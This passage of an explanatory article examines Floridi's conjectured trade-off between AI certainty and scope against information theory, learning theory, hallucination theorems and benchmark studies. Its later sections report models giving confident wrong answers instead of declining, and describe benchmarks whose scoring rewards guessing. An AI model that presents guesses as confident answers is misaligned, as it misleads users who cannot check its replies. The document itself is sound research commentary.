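The result then depends on how strictly the set is defined. If any fourteen rhyming lines count as a sonnet, a program that prints the same sonnet every time has a certainty of 1 on requests for sonnets. If the sonnet also has to be good, someone must decide which of an enormous number of possible sonnets qualify.

Another option is to let a randomly chosen reader decide. If even the best summary of a report would satisfy only 90% of readers, no system or human writer could score above 0.9 on that request. Training could not remove the remaining 10%, because it comes from disagreement among readers. But this limit has little to do with breadth, since a program that summarised only that report would face it too.

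*The Semiotic Channel Principle* (Picca, 2025) describes a trade-off between the expressive richness of a language model's output and the stability of people's interpretations of it. This trade-off does not rely on correct answers, so it suits poetry better than Floridi's formula does. But it does not measure error, since readers may disagree about what a poem means without anyone having made a mistake.

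### Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon information

Messina suggested to Floridi that Shannon information would be more practical and easier to compute than Kolmogorov complexity. Floridi agreed in a footnote but thought it would be unfair to adopt someone else's idea, and said he looked forward to Messina's forthcoming contribution. As of October 2026, Messina does not appear to have published it.

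The idea is still worth examining. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. If a variable X takes each value x with probability P(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

where Σ means the sum over all values. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them.

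Entropy matches the ordinary idea of breadth much better than Kolmogorov complexity does. If all strings of one million bits are equally likely inputs, the input entropy is one million bits. A system that accepts only one string has an input entropy of 0, however random the string looks, because the input is certain. Disabling half of the adding machine's million inputs lowers its input entropy from about 19.9 bits to 18.9, if people use all the available inputs equally often.

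Entropy depends on how often each input occurs, and a law firm and a primary school will send very different prompts to the same chatbot. It therefore reflects some of the context that Immediato says the original formula ignores. Developers can estimate entropy from samples of real use, although the estimates are rough for long texts.

However, changing the measure of scope does not make the inequality hold. If a program copies messages of n random bits, its inputs and outputs each have an entropy of n bits, so its scope is 2n. Its certainty is 1, so the product exceeds any k when n is large enough.

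### Fano's inequality

Information theory does contain a proven limit on error, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived. It concerns the uncertainty about the correct answer that is left once the system has seen the input. The name for this is conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. If there are N possible answers, Fano's inequality in its simplest form says that any system's average error probability, e, satisfies

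e ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1) / log₂ N

Suppose there are 1,024 possible answers and the input leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so the error is at least (3 − 1)/10, or 20%.

To see why, suppose a helper knows the correct answer and wants to pass it on to someone who has the input and the system's guess. The helper first says whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, the helper names the correct answer, which takes at most 10 bits. The second message is needed only in a fraction e of cases, so the helper sends at most 1 + 10e bits on average. That average must cover the missing 3 bits, so e must be at least 0.2.

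A slightly more exact version of the inequality gives a minimum error rate of about 22%. A system can achieve that rate if one answer has a probability of about 78% and the other 1,023 share the rest equally. If the input instead leaves eight equally likely answers, the uncertainty is still 3 bits, but the best possible guess is wrong 87.5% of the time. So the lowest achievable error rate can be far above Fano's bound.

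| Possible answers | Uncertainty left after the input | Lowest average error by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6 bits | 50% |
| 1,024 | 3 bits | 20% |
| 1,048,576 | 3 bits | 10% |
| 1,024 | None | No limit |
| 1,048,576 | None | No limit |

Worst-case error is never lower than average error, so in the 20% example certainty can be at most 0.8. This is a sound version of Floridi's remark that training cannot eliminate some errors. If a patient's symptoms fit several diseases equally well, a larger model cannot determine from those symptoms which disease the patient has.

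But an engineer can give the system more information, such as a blood test. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes the standard formula for the value of an extra observation. In the paper's notation,

I(X;Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here X is the unknown quantity, Z is the information the system already has and Y is the new observation. The formula subtracts the uncertainty left after the new observation from the uncertainty before it. The result is never negative, so on average extra information either helps or makes no difference. A system that accepts blood tests as well as symptoms has broader inputs and can reach higher certainty, which is the opposite of what Floridi's trade-off predicts.

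When the input fully determines the answer, Fano's inequality sets no minimum error, however broad the domain. The product of two 500-digit numbers can take an enormous number of values, but an ordinary program can calculate it correctly every time. The table also shows that increasing the number of possible answers from 1,024 to 1,048,576 halves the minimum error if the remaining uncertainty stays at 3 bits.

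Under Floridi's own definitions, Fano's inequality sets no limit, because Spec(x) is a function of the input. The input therefore fixes the correct answer, and the remaining uncertainty is zero. To use the inequality, a defender of the conjecture has to let the correct answer depend on facts that the input omits, as when someone asks a chatbot "Will it rain here tomorrow?" without naming a place. The defender could then argue that broad systems receive more ambiguous inputs than narrow ones. That is plausible for a chatbot compared with a calculator, but it is an observation about how people use these products, and it would not hold for a broad system that asked for the missing facts before answering.

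### Coverage, confidence and abstention

Floridi's suggestion that testers report coverage and confidence together is easier to apply than his inequality. Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, already use similar measures. Coverage is the share of inputs a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. One minus the risk could serve as Floridi's confidence.

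A system of this kind gives each possible answer a score for how likely it is to be right, and it abstains when the score falls below a threshold. The developer can plot the risk at each level of coverage to get a risk–coverage curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model faces 1,000 questions:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
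| Moderate | 800 | 24 | 80% | 3% |
| Strict | 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% |

Anyone with a set of marked questions can measure this trade-off between answering more and being right more often. The shape of the curve depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were random, the risk would stay near 10% at every threshold. A better model might answer 80% of the questions with a risk of 1% instead of 3%, so one model's curve does not limit the next model.

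Coverage also differs from scope. A system that answers 80% of a set of school arithmetic questions has the same coverage as one that answers 80% of a set of medical questions, so a tester has to report which questions were in the set. Risk is an average, so a low value does not rule out an input on which the system always fails.

Floridi's formula for certainty does not cover abstention, and the result depends on how abstention is counted. Suppose a program can receive a million questions, always answers 600,000 of them correctly, and always declines the rest. Its certainty is 0 if declining counts as an error, because it then errs every time on 400,000 inputs, and 1 if declining does not count.

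Other researchers treat an abstention differently from a wrong answer. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* applies its test of correctness only to results that a component returns. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines an AI system as one that either solves an instance of a task or abstains, possibly at random. Theorems about hallucination can also depend on this distinction, and proof-checking systems abstain when they cannot verify an answer.

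But if abstention carries no penalty, a program that answers "I don't know" to everything has a certainty of 1. Its set of inputs can be arbitrarily complex, so it violates Floridi's inequality despite being useless. A better restatement would be that no system can answer every question in a broad domain without ever being wrong. This is close to what people usually mean by the trade-off, and it allows a system to avoid errors by answering fewer questions. It still fails as a universal law, because a lookup table can correctly answer every question in any finite domain where the answers are settled.

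*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* argues that being both accurate and trusted conflicts with matching or exceeding human reasoning. A group trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate. This related trade-off replaces breadth with reasoning ability, which brings it closer to a claim about how hard a task is.

### Measuring the difficulty of the task

Floridi's scope does not distinguish copying a message from answering it, because it leaves out the specification. A defender of the conjecture could measure the specification instead. Let D be the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the correct output for every input the system accepts. D is tiny for copying and presumably very large for answering arbitrary questions.

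The inequality is still false when D replaces scope. A directory of a million telephone subscribers with randomly assigned seven-digit numbers has a D of about 23 million bits, roughly 23 per subscriber, and it can still be right every time. For any larger k, a big enough directory would also violate the inequality.

The length of a system's program does limit its certainty. A deterministic system whose program is shorter than D bits must fail on some input, because D is the length of the shortest program that never fails. A similar limit applies to randomized systems. If such a system gives the correct output more than half the time on every input, a short additional program can work out and return its most likely output. The combined program never fails, so it must be at least D bits long. Any system with a certainty above 0.5 must therefore be at least D bits long, minus a small constant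 for the additional program.

Scaling weakens this limit. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, so it cannot reproduce a table of 20 trillion random bits without mistakes. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters contains 24 trillion bits and might have enough room. Training might still fail to find the right parameters for the larger model, but no training method could make the smaller one reproduce the table without mistakes.

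Difficulty can also mean the time a task takes. A short program can find the prime factors of any whole number by trying every divisor, but for many 1,000-digit numbers it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists have proved that, for any reasonable time limit, some problems can't be solved within the limit but can be solved with more time. On such a problem, every system that keeps to the limit must give a wrong answer or no answer for some inputs, and more computation can remove these failures.

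These limits are real, but they apply to hard tasks, which are not always broad. Factoring is narrow but, as far as anyone knows, very hard for large numbers, while greeting people politely in a hundred languages is much broader and easy. If the conjecture were about difficulty, it would no longer separate calculators from chatbots as Floridi intended, and a developer could not conclude that narrowing a product would make perfect reliability possible.

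### Later use of the conjecture

No one appears to have published work that tests the inequality on a real system, uses it to design anything or estimates k. Later papers, such as Picca's, propose their own trade-offs using different quantities. The conjecture has therefore had little influence so far, although it is only sixteen months old.

In his July critique, Immediato called for an alternative model with terms for a system's performance in its particular domain, the influence of human oversight, and the friction and variability of its setting. *Epistemic Gain in M–Space* (Immediato, 2026) builds on this for fields such as power transmission and autonomous transport, where companies add AI to existing deterministic controllers, much as in the layered designs that Floridi recommends. Epistemic gain is a single number that sets the benefit of better foresight against the burden of oversight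 and friction, and it can change over time. Immediato treats a gain above zero as necessary for sustainable scaling, by which he means expanding the use of AI in an organisation. He also conjectures that returns diminish up to a "Scaling Failure Threshold", beyond which further upgrades destroy value.

This measure is closer than Floridi's formula to what a manager has to decide, but it does not restate the trade-off between certainty and scope. A system could become less reliable and still show a higher gain if its benefits grew faster than the cost of supervising it. Friction and oversight are also hard to measure, so two auditors might disagree about them, as they might about scope.

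## What theorems establish about unavoidable error

Floridi supports his conjecture with four bodies of proven theory, all of which hold even though his inequality fails. If one of them shows that broad systems must make mistakes, his idea holds even without his formula. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about hallucination in language models, which some journalists have taken to mean that hallucination is unavoidable.

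### Expressive languages and slow reasoning

Researchers in symbolic AI have long known that a richer language for stating facts can make reasoning much slower. Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque illustrated this in the 1980s with two small languages for describing concepts. In the simpler language, a user can describe "a person whose children are all doctors". The other also lets the user restrict a relation, as in "a person whose male children are all doctors". A program must then determine whether everyone who fits one description must also fit another. In the simpler language, the time this takes grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length. With the extra feature, the problem becomes co-NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time on some descriptions.

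Deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises is harder still in richer languages such as first-order logic, which can state that something is true of all objects or of at least one. In first-order logic the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly in every case.

These results are about slow or missing answers, not wrong ones. A standard prover for first-order logic never accepts an invalid conclusion, and with enough time it finds a proof of every valid one. But because the language is so expressive, the prover searches forever on some invalid conclusions, and its users get no answer. Brachman and Levesque's work therefore supports Floridi's conjecture only where a system has to answer every question by a deadline.

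### The No Free Lunch theorems

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the No Free Lunch theorems that Floridi cites. The theorems concern algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function. Averaged over all possible functions, all algorithms that never try the same point twice perform equally well, so none beats choosing untried points at random.

The same reasoning applies to learning from examples. Suppose an unknown rule labels ten objects "yes" or "no", and a learner has seen eight of the labels. There are four ways to label the remaining two objects. If all four are equally likely, any prediction gets one of the two labels right on average, so a learner that extends an obvious pattern does no better than one that tosses a coin.

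That result depends on treating every possible rule as equally likely. Almost all possible rules on a large domain have no pattern, and nobody could learn them from a sample. The problems people want solved usually have a lot of structure. For example, objects that look alike tend to behave alike, and sentences follow a grammar. A learner that exploits these regularities will do worse than chance on some patternless problems, but that matters little if nobody ever poses those problems.

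A related theorem concerns the worst case instead of the average. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give a version for any learning algorithm whose training examples number at most half of the possible inputs. For every such algorithm there is some true rule, and some set of inputs, on which its expected error is at least

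(p − 1) / 2p

where p is the number of possible answers. The learner has not seen at least half of the inputs, and on those a guess among p answers is wrong with probability (p − 1)/p. For yes-or-no questions the minimum is 25%. More examples can remove this minimum, and so can reliable knowledge about what kind of rule to expect.

Both versions establish that no learner can succeed on every conceivable task without assumptions about the task. Neither links error to breadth. Both hold the sets of inputs and outputs fixed and vary the correct answers, so Floridi's scope, S(M), stays the same. They also apply equally to a domain of ten objects and to the domain of all English sentences.

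### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

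Henry Rice extended the result in the 1950s to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Correctness is such a property, so no verifier can determine for every program whether it meets its specification.

Floridi takes this as evidence that formal guarantees are possible only in narrow domains. But Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must handle every program, while a developer needs a proof for just one. Programmers can write a program and its proof together, avoiding constructions they cannot reason about. The theorem does not prevent this or limit how broad such a program can be.

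Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever or accept inputs of any length. A neural network with a maximum input length and a fixed number of steps always finishes. Given a complete specification, a verifier could in principle check such a network by running it on every input. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice, but cleverer proof methods can sometimes reduce the computation required.

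Floridi also cites two works about practical obstacles. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong safety guarantees for modern AI are often achievable only in simplified simulations. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry proposed layers of assurance in 2022 because they considered complete verification infeasible for systems in changing, unstructured surroundings. These works are better evidence for Floridi's conjecture than Rice's theorem because they deal with the kinds of system he has in mind. But they describe what engineers can currently do and do not prove that a system with broad scope must err.

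Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies a Rice-style argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is competent across very many kinds of task. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them and a budget of resources, and concludes that any computable procedure for certifying AGI will either wrongly approve some systems or miss some that qualify. Even if the argument is sound, it limits how reliably AGI can be certified, not how well a system can perform. Approximate checks are also much easier. If a tester can draw tasks at random from the stated distribution and score each from 0 to 1, about 26,500 tasks are enough to estimate the system's average score to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

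### How much data a learner needs

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A PAC guarantee means that, with high probability ("probably"), the learner finds a rule with a low error rate ("approximately correct"). In the simplest case, the learner chooses from a finite number of candidate rules, |H|, one of which is exactly right. It sees m random examples and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them.

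Let ε be the highest error rate the user will accept. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

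Suppose each rule can be written in 1,000 bits, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Then ln |H| is about 693, and for 99% confidence ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by the maximum error rate of 0.01 gives about 69,800 examples.

| Candidate rules | Highest error rate | Confidence | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1% | 99% | 69,800 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% | 99% | 698,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1% | 99.9999% | 70,700 |
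| 2²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% | 99% | 139,100 |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the data. Squaring the number of candidates, from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰⁰, only about doubles the data needed, and raising the confidence adds almost none.

More expressive learners do need more data, which is why Floridi reads PAC theory as support, but the formula contains no minimum error. For any target error rate ε above zero, some finite number of examples is enough, though the formula doesn't guarantee a rate of exactly zero because ε is in the denominator. This is evidence against a fixed error that "no amount of training" can remove. On a domain of a million equally likely inputs, an error rate below one in a million means no errors, so a learner there could reach a certainty of 1.

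The guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples and the learner can find a candidate that fits, which can take an impractical amount of computation. One of the candidates must also be exactly right. If none is, the error rate cannot fall below that of the best candidate, however much data the learner gets. Developers can lower this floor by choosing a larger model that can represent more rules.

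The formula would require about a quadrillion examples for a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. It is much too loose to predict how well large language models perform.

### Hallucination by diagonalization

The best-known impossibility result about hallucination is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper treats a language model as a computable function that always returns an answer, and assumes that each question has one correct answer. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one question it gets wrong.

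Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model B's, and so on:

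| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Constructed truth | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often, which is to require the constructed answer to question 3 to differ from the answers of models A, B and C, the answer to question 4 to differ from those of the first four models, and so on. Model A is then wrong about every question, and model C is wrong about every question from question 3 onwards.

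The proof is valid, but it uses an artificial truth built to contradict the models. If the list contains every model that runs within a certain kind of time limit, the constructed truth is still computable, so a slower program outside the list could answer every question correctly. Xu and colleagues also prove that for every computable model there is some truth it cannot reproduce without error, though that truth can differ from model to model, and another model may get it entirely right. These results rule out a universal learner, one that could master every computable truth, but they don't show that any particular body of knowledge, such as medicine or English law, is beyond every model.

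Xu and colleagues connect the theorem to ordinary tasks by listing problems that language models cannot solve in general. One is writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, and each additional character doubles the number. Another is the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. No fast general method for it exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

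They argue that adding layers or data to a model will not help with a task that needs exponential time, because the bigger model still runs in polynomial time. This is right if inputs can be any length, but for inputs up to a fixed length, a large enough model may have all the computation it needs.

The paper makes two exceptions. The first is for refusals, which don't count as hallucinations however many there are, so a model that never answers a question never hallucinates. If the model answers any question outside its training data, the proof supplies "some formal world" in which that answer is wrong, though this need not be our world. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that draw on databases, search engines or other external knowledge, because these models receive information about the truth from outside the training examples. This second exception applies only if the external tool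 has access to the truth in question. If the tool is a fixed program, such as a calculator, the model and the tool together are just another computable function, and the same proof applies to them.

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers must not let language models make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. That may be good advice, but their theorem does not establish it, because the theorem gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong or which real questions it will get wrong.

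### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that hallucination is inevitable in this sense and strengthen the result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this ground truth, because such a program would itself be a model without errors. They also prove that the probability of errors can be made arbitrarily small.

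An infinite set can have a very small probability. Suppose a user picks a whole number, starting from 0, and each number is half as likely as the one before. A model that fails on every number from 20 upwards fails on infinitely many inputs, but the user picks one of them less than once in a million tries.

Their proof uses a crude learner that memorises an acceptable answer to each question in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. Very long questions are rare, because the probabilities of all question lengths add up to one. With enough training data, the learner will almost certainly have seen nearly all of the short questions that users are likely to ask. The probability of a hallucination can therefore fall below any chosen level above zero, whatever the correct answers are.

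The theorem allows a question to have many acceptable answers, so it covers requests for poems as well as sums. It assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that training questions come from the same distribution as later ones. If developers know roughly how question lengths are distributed, they can calculate a sufficient amount of data in advance. If they don't, some finite amount is still sufficient, but they cannot know in advance how much.

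The amount is enormous, since 26 letters and a space make about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and memorising most of them would be impossible. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth if it has to succeed for every possible truth. They take this as a reason to make stronger assumptions about natural language, which has regularities that a learner can use. Their result shows that diagonalization cannot be the reason if developers fail to make hallucinations negligible, but it does not predict that they will succeed.

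Whether improbable errors matter depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare them with the errors engineers accept in data compression, where a method can lose information in a few very unlikely cases. An attacker, however, may search for the inputs on which a system fails. Floridi's certainty measures this worst case, and the memorising learner's certainty is 0 if there is any unseen question to which an empty string is not an acceptable answer. The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues rules out a fixed minimum for average error but does not cover worst-case error.

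### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive an error rate for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their theorem assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

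The argument begins with a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that 20% of the facts in a large training set appear there exactly once. Then about 20% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training set. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly this much probability in total. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. The model therefore hallucinates about 20% of the time when it states facts of this kind.

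In their simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The bound holds even if the training data contain no mistakes.

The bound is informative only for some kinds of fact. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so the term with 300 in it comes to about 0.82, which exceeds any realistic share of facts mentioned only once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that another version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala likewise remark that this version is meaningful only when falsehoods outnumber facts by far more than the number of documents. When a bound is vacuous, the theorem no longer requires errors, but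 they may still occur.

Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of the different items appear only once, however large the collection grows. But their bound depends on single mentions as a share of all mentions, which can still shrink as the collection grows. In a long English book, for instance, around half of the different words may appear only once, yet they make up a small part of the text.

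The theorem does not imply that a model will err on facts that appear many times in its training data or on facts that follow rules, such as sums. An extremely broad model could make none of the errors the theorem predicts, while a narrow model trained only on lunch reports would make many. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers normally train it further in ways that make it less calibrated and less prone to hallucinate.

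### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They relate a model's errors to a simpler problem, in which a classifier has to say whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. They prove that

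generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of erroneous ones and δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. This classifier can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts an erroneous statement. The model then generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the statement's weight of 1/(2E) in the test.
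- It rejects a valid statement. Because of calibration, the model must generate low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. There are too few valid statements to account for much of this (at most V/E), so most of what it generates at low probability is erroneous.

Adding the two cases gives the bound. If a model's probabilities misclassify 10% of the test statements, the model will produce errors about 20% of the time, minus the two small corrections.

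For arbitrary facts, the new theorem gives a tighter bound than the earlier one. Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20% of which concern someone whose birthday appears only once. If the model is perfectly calibrated at the threshold, the theorem implies that its error rate is at least about 18%, with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to this minimum, so the bound cannot be improved much.

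Other errors come from models that are poorly suited to the task, and a better model can remove them. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. When a sentence begins "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" without using the first word. If both openings are equally common, it errs at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limit. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

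In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a harder limit for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. No amount of training would improve accuracy beyond a critical depth of reasoning, which Guo puts at between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. This would be an example of what Floridi describes, but it needs independent checking. Even if the claim is correct, the limit depends on a network's width and number of layers, both of which developers can increase. Guo also reports that systems with external tools outperform reasoning models on some software tasks.

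### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that all language models must hallucinate. Their simple counterexample looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for well-formed sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that it cannot be calibrated, but the lack of calibration is not a problem here. Calibration matters for base models, which have had only pretraining, because the usual training objective favors it.

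They attribute the errors that remain after later training partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most.

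Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. A model that is 95% sure can expect half a point, so it should answer. Errors that come from bad incentives are not mathematically necessary, and developers can reduce them without making a model narrower.

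### Valid output against varied output

The proven result closest to Floridi's trade-off concerns the variety of what a model can produce. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025) study a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language on an infinite list of candidates and must produce new valid strings. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for many collections of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

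Here breadth conflicts with correctness. A learner can avoid invalid strings by keeping its output to a safe subset of the language, but it then loses variety. The conflict depends on learning from valid examples alone. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that a learner also given invalid strings, labelled as such, can eventually achieve both breadth and correctness. Language models get some of this information when people mark their answers as bad. The theorem also allows unlimited time and strings of unlimited length, so it gives no error rate for a real model.

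### Where error is provably unavoidable

The strongest result concerns undecidable questions. Suppose a randomized system must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program, however long, will stop. If it were right more than half the time about every program, taking its more likely answer for each one would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. No training or engineering can therefore raise its certainty above 0.5, which tossing a coin achieves.

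A chatbot that accepted every possible question would have to deal with such programs, so breadth does lead to error here. Majumdar similarly argues that a broad enough class of tasks includes some that no algorithm can solve, and that excluding them makes the claim to be a "universal problem solver" meaningless. But a narrow system that answered only halting questions would have the same limit. Real systems also have a maximum prompt length, so they can receive only a finite set of questions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, although the questions can still be hard.

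| Task | Proven result | Ways to avoid the error |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable yes-or-no questions of any length | Every system that always answers is wrong about some | Declining to answer |
| Problems that need more steps than the time limit allows | Every system that always answers in time is wrong about some | More time, or declining |
| Arbitrary facts, with a calibrated model | The error rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen once | More mentions of those facts, a database, or declining |
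| Any conceivable rule, learned from few examples | For each learner, some rule produces a high error rate | More examples, or knowledge of the rule's structure |
| The full range of a language, learned from valid strings alone | For many collections of languages, no learner covers the range without errors | Less variety, or examples of invalid strings |

The theorems therefore show that a system that has to answer every question will make mistakes if the questions include some that no program can settle, or some that the system lacks the time or information to settle. For questions with computable answers, no theorem sets a minimum error that persists as the system gains time and information, however many subjects the questions cover.

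## What experiments show about reliability in broader models

The theorems don't show how scaling affects reliability in practice, so researchers have to measure it. On average, larger and newer models make fewer mistakes on the same test, even though they handle a wider range of tasks. But they are still inconsistent and often fail to recognise their own errors. None of the experiments measures Floridi's certainty, C(M), because C(M) depends on the single hardest input.

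### Wrong answers in place of refusals

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers. The later models were mostly larger, and developers had trained many of them to follow instructions. The researchers tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that it declined or evaded the question.

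Later models gave more correct answers and evaded far fewer questions, but many of the replies that replaced evasions were confident mistakes. The models learned to solve hard problems while still failing some that people consider easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely trust the answers. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

The paper's title is easy to misread, because the share of correct answers went up. The kind of failure got worse, because a model that didn't answer correctly was now more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid the question.

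The newest GPT model in that study was GPT-4, from 2023, and developers have since trained some models to decline more often. In a 2025 post called *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more correct answers than o4-mini, but it gave about a third as many wrong ones, mostly because it answered fewer questions. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would still have got about 36% wrong. The newer model's error rate was ten percentage points lower than that, which suggests it has some ability to identify questions it would get wrong. That ability is limited, because it still erred on more than half of the questions it answered.

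### Simple questions with checked answers

A test can understate a model's reliability if its answer key contains mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from fifteen popular tests of school mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. This left 3,000 questions, which they call platinum benchmarks. On one set of arithmetic problems, about three-quarters of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the test.

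The remaining errors were real, and larger models made fewer of them. The scores below average the error rates over five categories of text questions:

| Smaller model | Error rate | Larger model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.02% | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.88% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.88% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.08% |
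| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.96% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.16% |
| Mistral Small | 11.09% | Mistral Large | 3.5% |

The numbers in the Llama names are parameter counts in billions, so the error rate halved as size increased nearly sixfold. The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, got 13 of the 2,752 text questions wrong and made no mistakes on ten of the fourteen text benchmarks. These were the leading models of January 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

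The larger models did better on these simple questions, even though they can also do much more. If there were a strong trade-off between breadth and average accuracy, they should have done worse. The result is evidence against the looser idea that a model has to give up accuracy on easy tasks to take on harder ones, but it does not contradict Floridi's inequality, which allows average error to fall.

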